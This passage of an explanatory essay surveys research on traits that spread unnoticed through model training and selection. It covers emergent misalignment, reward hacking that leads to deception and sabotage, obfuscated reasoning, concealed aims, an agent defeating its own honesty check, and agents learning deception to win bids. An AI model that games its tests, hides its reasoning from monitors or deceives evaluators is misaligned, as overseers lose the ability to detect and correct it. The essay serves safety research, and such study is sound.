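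Nadaf also found that the loss curves about seven times as sharply along the persona directions as along random directions. If the persona directions were loss-invisible, the loss would be flat along them.

### Replications and weaker results

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They also trained each model on secure code and counted only the difference between the two versions as emergent misalignment. GPT-4o showed the effect. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both runs, and three others showed it in one. The effect was more common in larger models (r = 0.67), but they cite an earlier study of models with up to 32 billion parameters that found a non-significant trend in the opposite direction.

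They also found that misalignment appeared late. On average, models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task at the last checkpoint before a significant difference emerged. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance. The coupling may still have been present earlier, because a persona can grow steadily for some time before it changes which answer the model gives, and Nadaf's more sensitive measure showed movement by step 20. Even so, a developer can often stop training before the unscored trait has moved far enough to matter.

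Misalignment may not require harmful training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for stronger evidence in this field, reports fine-tuning models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% and 4.52% respectively were misaligned, comparable to the 4.01% that Kaczér and colleagues found with insecure code. Either training on harmless but odd preferences can also strengthen a bad persona, or the usual test counts some merely strange answers as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) somewhat supports the second explanation. It finds that measuring misalignment with a single rate can lead researchers to mistake lost ability for changed behaviour, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

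Researchers also disagree about how easily the effect reverses. Wang and colleagues suppressed it completely with 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found an equally quick recovery, but traced most of it to a difference in response length between the two datasets. When the lengths were matched, models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

### Misalignment after reward hacking

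Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend, such as by making a program exit early so its tests appear to pass. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment in production-like training. They told models about possible hacks, in the prompt or through made-up documents added to the training data, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated tests. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) summarises this misbehaviour as including deception and sabotage of research.

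The evaluator rewarded hacking, so the hitchhiking traits were the deception and sabotage that appeared on other prompts, which it did not score. The Price equation, applied to the coding answers alone, cannot account for traits that those answers do not contain, so the carrier must again be shared parameters. What the model associates with hacking then affects which other traits change. MacDiarmid and colleagues found much less misalignment when the training prompt said that hacking was allowed.

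The result has been weaker in open models. Versions of Olmo, a fully open model, learned to hack in similar coding environments, and the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 10 to 13% misalignment over several tests. Most of that came from one test in which the model could frame a colleague, and in one run it did so 65% of the time. A control trained the same way but with the hacks disabled also became slightly more misaligned. In two of four open models, training on the documents about hacking raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's open models did not learn to hack without hints in the prompt.

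Wang and colleagues tested reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Deception and sabotage resemble cheating on a test more than praising dictators does. Perhaps hacking mostly spreads to similar behaviour, and spreads further only when the model associates hacking with being generally bad.

### Reasoning text that nobody scores

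Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading it. If the evaluator scores only the final answer, training can still change the reasoning in two ways. Reinforcement learning usually reinforces the reasoning along with the answer, so reasoning that tends to precede rewarded answers becomes more common, as chattiness did in the four-answer example. The same parameters also produce the reasoning and the answer, so a change to one can affect the other.

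Wang and colleagues saw such a change in o3-mini. Before training, its reasoning often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After training that rewarded incorrect advice, the reasoning, which was not scored, became more revealing and mentioned other characters more often, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona. Models rewarded for correct advice did this much less, so reinforcement learning alone does not explain the change.

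In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report that a model's reasoning can become obfuscated even when nothing in training penalises its content. They measure this with the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. If it is zero, a monitor that reads the reasoning can do no better than guess from the general rate of misbehaviour. Even if it is positive, the information may be in a form the monitor cannot use. Rewarding mutual information during training prevented obfuscation, even when they also trained the model against a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) uses a similar objective after training to repair reasoning that has already become less informative.

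One open 32-billion-parameter model that learned to hack kept reasoning about the problem in the ordinary way, then cheated in its answer. A possible cause is a training penalty for departing from the original model, which pulls the reasoning back towards its old form while the reward for cheating acts on the answer. In a comparison of two smaller runs, mismatches between reasoning and answer were more common in the run with the stronger penalty. With only one run per setting, this explanation remains a guess.

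### Telling the model that the bad behaviour is allowed

If the broad change depends on what the bad behaviour implies about the model, changing that implication should reduce the spread. Inoculation prompting does this by including in the training prompts an instruction that asks for or permits the bad behaviour. The developer removes the instruction after training. Two papers from October 2025 with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* describe the method, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

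Part of the effect follows from the loss. The loss for imitating a token that the model gives probability p is −log p, and its slope with respect to the token's logit is p − 1. If the model gives a bad answer a probability of 1%, the slope is −0.99. If an instruction raises that probability to 90%, the slope is only −0.10, so the answer pushes the parameters about a tenth as hard. Training also puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction.

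Wichers and colleagues tested the idea on harmless traits by training a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned almost as much playfulness as it would have otherwise, but almost no brevity. Prompts that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to be better at preventing the model from learning it. In the insecure-code experiment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary.

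But the trait remained, and Tan and colleagues could bring it out by telling the model "You are evil" and, to some extent, "You write insecure code". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that harmless instructions could do the same. GPT-4.1 trained with the "evil assistant" instruction gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model and a model trained on secure code did not.

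They found similar hidden misalignment after other common remedies. The cues in the table are features of the test prompt that resemble the training data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
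| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | near 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code with educational requests | near 0 | 7.1% |

The mixtures are the most worrying, because real training data will contain a few bad examples among many good ones. In the example with n and b, harmless chat would penalise any misbehaviour on other subjects, which would push b back to zero and n up to 1. In a real network, the persona can survive and appear only on prompts that look like the bad examples, because the harmless data do not penalise it there. A broad trait that any test would have found then stays dormant until a prompt contains the right cue.

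The third row is more encouraging. Ten thousand harmless examples removed nearly all of the behaviour. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions while being instructed to do so. Repeating the instruction after training produced 11.6% misaligned answers when the model had trained on its own wrong answers, as in reinforcement learning, and 21.6% when it had trained on another model's. Harmless variants of the instruction had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. Inoculation may therefore work better in reinforcement learning than these fine-tuning experiments suggest, though a replication with Qwen3-32B found no such advantage.

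### Keeping behaviours in separate parameters

Gradient routing tests the shared-parameter account more directly. The basic method, described in *Gradient Routing* (2024), uses a mask to limit which parts of the network each training example's gradient can change. A developer can confine unwanted behaviour to one part and delete that part after training.

Ward and colleagues adapted this to reward hacking. They added two sets of new neurons to a model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flagged an answer as a hack, training on it updated only the second set. All other answers updated both sets. The monitor never changed the reward, so hiding a hack did not increase it.

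Ward and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles, letting the model rewrite the test that checked its answer. The monitor detected only the crudest hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. When they penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using that hack but removed a constraint from the test in about 26% of its answers, a hack the monitor could not detect. With routing, the full model hacked in up to 38% of its answers, but deleting the second set brought hacking of every kind close to zero. When the model was trained without routing, deleting one set left the rate at about 22%. In a version of the puzzles that allowed no hacking, the routed model also solved about 16 percentage points more than the original model did.

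This shows that routing can confine a behaviour the monitor detects. It is weaker evidence about undetected behaviour, because the undetectable hacks never became common during training. The easy hack already earned full reward, so training put little pressure on the model to find others.

Ward and colleagues provide a better test in a larger experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding work, half of which contained reward hacking, but labelled only a fifth of the hacks. About 44% of the unlabelled records contained hacks, and these updated both sets of neurons. After one set was deleted, the model hacked in none of 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to. A model trained without routing hacked in roughly 80%, and one trained on perfectly filtered data hacked in about 30%. The dataset was fixed, so the model could not explore, and the deleted neurons must have affected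 what the others learned from the unlabelled hacks. They may have absorbed most of the learning, or they may have made hacks so likely that there was little left to learn, much as an inoculation prompt does. Ward and colleagues think their evidence for absorption is weak.

The result supports the view that different hacks share parameters, since labels on some of them largely determined where the rest were learned. But the experiment used only one run per method. The hacking rate of zero is lower than separation alone should produce, because the original model hacked in about 30% of the tasks when told to, so the training must also have removed some of its existing tendency to hack. In some smaller experiments, routing reduced performance on the intended task, probably because useful skills ended up in the deleted neurons.

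Ward and colleagues measured reward hacking in these comparisons and did not test whether routing prevents the wider deception and sabotage that can follow it. So there is good evidence that separation can stop one hack from bringing others with it, but no comparable evidence yet that it can prevent emergent misalignment. Nadaf's experiment comes closest, though the trained behaviour disappeared along with the misalignment. In July 2026, Anthropic described a related method that keeps dangerous knowledge in modules a developer can switch off, but that method concerns what a model knows more than how it tends to behave.

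### Whether training would keep a concealed aim

The most feared kind of hidden misbehaviour is a concealed aim that developers did not intend. Suppose a model with such an aim behaves well in training because good behaviour earns reward and so protects the aim from being changed. The evaluator sees only the good behaviour. If the aim produces that behaviour, it is a cause of the score, and training strengthens it for the same reason it strengthens any useful skill, rather than carrying it along as a hitchhiker.

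*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that training may preserve hidden aims. A reward-seeking model, which acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, can behave identically to an aligned one while a grader is watching. Training against misbehaviour may then teach the reward-seeker only that its beliefs about the grader were wrong, and leave its underlying preference intact.

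Researchers tested for reward-seeking by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a certain coding style, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The more closely the copies followed the grader's preference, the more reward-seeking the model was judged to be. In checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, sensitivity to the grader tended to grow as training went on, while sensitivity to the other authorities changed much less. Late in the run, the model's honesty also depended strongly on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

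The growth is to be expected if reward-seeking helps to earn reward, and it does not show that o3 had a further aim to protect. Under Højmark and colleagues' definition, a reward-seeker may value the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their test cannot distinguish the two.

On the other side, a concealed aim has costs. The model has to work out what its aim requires and how to hide it, whereas a model that simply does the task can spend that effort on the task. Joe Carlsmith considers this cost in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, among the reasons why training might select against models that scheme, though he leaves open how much it matters. The example with n and b makes the disagreement more exact. Let b now be the strength of the aim and n a direct habit of doing the task well, and add a small cost to the loss:

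L = ½(n + 3b − 1)² + c·b

Without the penalty, training ends at b = 0.3, because the task is solved and the gradient is zero. With the penalty, n gradually takes over b's part of the task. Once the task loss is low, b falls by about ηc/10 per step. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and c = 0.001, the aim disappears after roughly 30,000 steps. An aim that contributed nothing to the task would fall by ηc per step and disappear after 3,000. Usefulness protects the aim only while training has no way to produce the same behaviour with a smaller penalty.

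The outcome therefore depends on whether the model could perform as well with less computation, and whether gradient descent can reach that solution from where the model is. For routine tasks, a direct habit seems likely to take less computation. For long and varied tasks, a model may need to reason about goals anyway, and one more step of reasoning about the grader might add very little. If the extra computation does not affect the loss at all, as when the evaluator ignores the length of the reasoning, only weight decay, noise and interference from other learning would weaken the aim.

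Training does not penalise a dormant aim at all, because the aim gets no gradient, and planted backdoors have survived ordinary fine-tuning in the same way. But an aim that makes a model behave well in training cannot be entirely dormant there, because the model must recognise on each input that it is being graded, and the parameters it uses to do so affect its answers and get gradients. An aim that becomes active only on a rare cue avoids these gradients, but it does not raise the score, so training would not have favoured it. It would have to come from earlier training in which it was active, from bad examples hidden among good ones, or from someone who planted it. Højmark and colleagues' test would miss such an aim unless the test prompts happened to contain the cue.

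## Where selection among models returns in gradient-trained systems

A single gradient run has no linkage, but developers rarely train a model once and release the result. They train several versions, test them, keep one and build the next model from it. Each choice keeps or discards a whole network, including traits the test did not measure, so linkage returns between runs.

Suppose two runs of the toy model with k = 0 start from different random values. One ends with a scored output u of 0.98 and an unscored trait h of 0.3, and the other ends with u = 0.99 and h = 0.7. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model gets h = 0.7, although h affected neither score.

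### What developers choose between

Training programs usually save checkpoints, and developers often pick the one that tests best. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), for example, includes results from the checkpoint with the highest success rate. These scores can be unreliable. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that task scores often fluctuate from one pretraining checkpoint to the next. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), averaging grammar test scores over several checkpoints, instead of using only the last, changed the apparent winner in five or six of 12 comparisons.

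Even when a checkpoint is chosen mostly by luck, its unscored traits come with it. This usually matters little between neighbouring checkpoints, which have nearly the same weights, but it matters more between checkpoints far apart in training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, broad misalignment tended to appear only after a model had learned most of the insecure-code task, so a developer who chose a later checkpoint to get the last gains in task performance could have picked up the misalignment too.

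Runs with different random seeds or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) differ more than checkpoints from a single run do. If developers keep the winning network, they keep all its traits. If they keep only its settings and train again with a new seed, traits that arose by chance in the first run disappear, and only those caused by the settings return. One setting that causes such a trait is the clipping limit, which reversed the change in entropy in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

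Population-based training selects among models during training. Several networks learn by gradient in parallel, and periodically the weaker ones receive copies of the stronger ones' weights, along with slightly altered versions of the stronger ones' training settings. Lo and Zhao relate the method to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned. The copies also inherit whatever their parents had by accident, so an unscored trait can spread through the population within one training job.

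Merging averages the weights of several models. The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six checkpoints, with later ones counting more. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) combines selection with merging by averaging the checkpoints with the best validation results. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports testing 22 merges but keeping a single checkpoint, which scored 77.39 on English accuracy against 77.28 for the best equal-weight merge.

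Developers can also merge separately trained models. *Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 24.08 for a model made by averaging two such models, compared with 22.97 for the better of the two alone. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merges up to 12 publicly available fine-tuned models for each base model. A product built by merging public models inherits traits from training runs that its developers never saw.

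### Twenty runs, two with a hidden trait

Suppose a developer trains 20 models and two of them have a hidden trait unrelated to their scores. The model with the best score has a 10% chance of having the trait. If the developer builds every later model from that model, either all of them start with the trait or none do.

Now suppose the trait raises the score by d, and the developer chooses with the softmax rule from Eicher's simulation, where β is the strength of selection. If the runs are otherwise equally good, the probability of choosing one with the trait is

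2e^(βd) / (2e^(βd) + 18)

For βd = 1 this is 2e/(2e + 18), about 23%. For βd = 3 it is 69%.

Most developers choose the model with the highest score, but scores contain random error. If the error follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, choosing the highest measured score gives exactly the softmax probabilities. βd = 1 then means the trait's advantage is about 0.8 standard deviations of the error. An advantage too small to notice in any one comparison can therefore more than double the chance that the chosen model has the trait.

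Merging changes the spread of outcomes but not the expected shift. Suppose all 20 runs are fine-tunes of one base model, and the trait is a shift of 1 in a single parameter, present in two of the runs. An equal average of the 20 always has a shift of 0.1. Choosing one run gives a shift of 1 with probability 10% and no shift otherwise, so the expected shift is also 0.1. A tenth of the shift may not produce a tenth of the behaviour, since a behaviour can vanish below some threshold.

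The risk also builds up over generations. Suppose a tenth of the runs acquire the trait in each generation, and later training never removes it. After five rounds of choosing one run and building on it, the probability that the current model has the trait is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, even though the trait never helped a run get chosen.

### A habit that passed from model to model

A new model can also inherit traits from an old one by training on data that the old one wrote. Subliminal learning shows that such data can transmit a trait even when readers see no sign of it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a visible case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. The increase was harmless but continued in later models.

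OpenAI traced the habit to the reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, though, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers generated without the Nerdy instructions as in answers generated with them.

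The habit was rewarded by mistake in one setting and was carried into the others. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples of them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a model's rewarded answers become training data, but it does not separate the effect of the reused answers from that of the reward. Users and employees noticed the goblins because the word is odd, and they might have taken longer to notice a slight increase in flattery.

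### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some systems now run mutation and selection on AI agents directly. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one coding agent, made of a language model with fixed weights and a program that gave it tools and instructions. At each step, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent read the logs of its own test, proposed an improvement and edited a copy of its program. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive.

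After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, compared with 20% for the first agent. Each child inherited its parent's whole program, so unscored code could be passed on along with the code that raised the score. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. The improvements also worked with a language model that the search had not used, raising its score from 19.0% to 59.5%. An unscored behavior written into the program could transfer in the same way.

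Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in these agents, but warn that such a loop could amplify misalignment if the test leaves out safety. In another search, they scored agents on whether they had stopped inventing the results of tools they never ran. One agent got a perfect score of 2 after two modifications by defeating the check rather than fixing the fault, while the best honest attempt scored 1.67. This is reward hacking, not hitchhiking, but the trick would tend to spread because high scorers become parents more often.

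University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that the test limits how good a self-improving agent can become. Changing what the test measures also changes which traits can hitchhike. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants do. This test can detect a change that helps an agent's descendants without affecting the agent's own score, which an ordinary test would miss.

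#### Side effects on safety

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured an unscored trait, refusal of harmful requests, before and after such searches. In one experiment, a program spent 20 rounds looking for the arrangement of model calls that solved the most coding problems. On a separate set of requests for malicious code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

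The winning arrangement seemed harmless: it made three attempts at each problem and had a model choose the best one. On harmful requests, however, the model tended to choose the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful. The same step therefore improved the coding score and weakened safety, so pleiotropy is a better explanation than linkage. When the model was told to consider safety in its choice, the refusal rate recovered only to 13.1%.

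Agents can also change by saving notes on past work. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies over three rounds of software repair. With these notes in its prompt, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the notes merely as references raised the rate to 66.9%. The comparison agent had no notes, so any long coding text might have had the same effect as the strategies. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar decline in household and web tasks, although all the stored experience came from harmless work.

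Safety declined gradually over 200 steps when models trained by gradient on problems they had set themselves. But in a simulated customer service job, an agent with a memory behaved stably until about round 60 and then abruptly got worse, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. The agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

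### Deception that helps to win

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied pairs of agents bidding for contracts. Each agent has a private description of its real abilities, and a client chooses between the two using only their public statements. An auditor who sees the private descriptions counts the false claims but has no influence on the outcome. After a session, the agent reflects on what happened and rewrites its strategy. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor.

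When given no instruction about deception, the six models won an average of 6% of bids before rewriting their strategies and 37% afterwards. The share of turns with a deceptive claim rose from 48% to 63%. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood had little room to rise because it was already between 84% and 94% before the rewriting.

The client in this experiment could not check the agents' claims, so deception was invisible to the evaluator. But a false claim could win the contract, so deception could itself earn reward, as hint-following could in the arithmetic experiment, rather than only being carried along with other traits. It is unclear how much deception helped. Wins increased about sixfold while deceptive turns increased by a third, so the agents probably also became more persuasive in other ways. In single-round bidding, permission to deceive made the claims denser but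 did not clearly improve the win rate.

A comparison with honest strategies might have settled this, but the agents told to evolve honestly still deceived. Two of them made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, more than the roughly 3.7 from agents without such guidance, though in a smaller share of turns. Ying and colleagues also call deception "evolutionarily stable", which would mean a population of deceivers can resist invasion by other strategies. The experiment did not test that, because each agent rewrote its strategy only once and there was no evolving population.

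### Discarding flagged models or training against the detector

Selection can carry a hidden flaw into every later model, but a developer can also use it to keep flaws out. Suppose 10 of 100 runs misbehave, and a detector catches 80% of those without flagging any good ones. Discarding the eight flagged runs leaves two bad runs among 92, which lowers the rate from 10% to 2.2%. If one of those two becomes the parent of the next generation, the detector that missed it may well miss the same flaw in its descendants. A second detector that caught 80% of what the first one missed would reduce the rate to about 0.4%.

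The developer could instead add a penalty to the loss whenever the detector flags a model. In the worst case, the misbehaving models learn only to avoid detection, and all 10 still misbehave. The penalty beats discarding only if it actually corrects more than about 78% of them. The model that Ward and colleagues penalised came close to the worst case when it switched to a hack their monitor could not detect.

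*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) makes this argument with harsher numbers. It assumes that only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, one that pursues what its developers intend, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so a developer who keeps trying new ideas until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. But if every misaligned model that fails has a near neighbour in weight space that passes, training against the test will probably just move the model to that neighbour, and the chance stays at about 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but MacDermott offers the 10% as an intuition.

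*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same forum, objects that training on the test may also make more models aligned. By Bayes' rule,

odds(aligned, given a pass) = P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) × odds(aligned)

Training against the test pushes the first factor towards 1, because misaligned models learn to pass, but it may also raise the second. In MacDermott's example, training would be the better option if it produced aligned models more than half the time, even if the test had become useless. According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake the test and its values may still be forming. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* likewise argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce it.

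Other objections concern the assumptions behind discarding. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter adds that ideas from one research community tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, all 100 runs descend from one flawed parent, so there is no good run to keep. Discarding also takes a lot of training, with an average of between five and six full runs for each pass in MacDermott's example. The reply therefore recommends using a good test on trial runs to decide which training methods to abandon.

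Repeatedly discarding models that fail the detector also becomes a kind of training. A developer who looks at which runs failed, adjusts the settings and tries again is running a slow mutation–selection loop with the detector as evaluator. Each round favours models that pass, including those that are good at concealment. MacDermott acknowledges that developers normally search this way, but thinks the process is still much closer to random sampling than gradient descent is. That seems right for a few rounds, but less so for an automated search over thousands of candidates.

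### What to record

A developer needs to know where each model came from to notice an inherited trait. For each candidate, the developer should record the starting weights, the seed and settings, and every model whose outputs went into the training data. For each choice between candidates, the developer should record the number of candidates, the test used to choose and the winning margin. The record should also list the detectors used in training or in earlier rounds of selection, because passing one of those is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

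If a developer gives every candidate model the same fixed prompts and saves the answers, they can later measure a trait that nobody had thought of at the time. The discarded candidates' answers matter as much as the winner's, because the pattern across related models suggests where the trait came from.

| Which models have the trait | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| Some runs from a parent without it | Seed, data order or settings of those runs |
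| All runs from a parent without it | Shared training data or reward |
| All runs from a parent with it | Inherited weights |
| Runs from unrelated parents, trained on one model's outputs | Those outputs |

These are only leads, and confirming them requires retraining from a different parent or without the suspect data. A small sample can also miss a trait. If none of 20 runs has it, the true rate among such runs could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The weights of a few discarded runs are also worth keeping, so that they can be tested again if someone later discovers the cue for a dormant behaviour.
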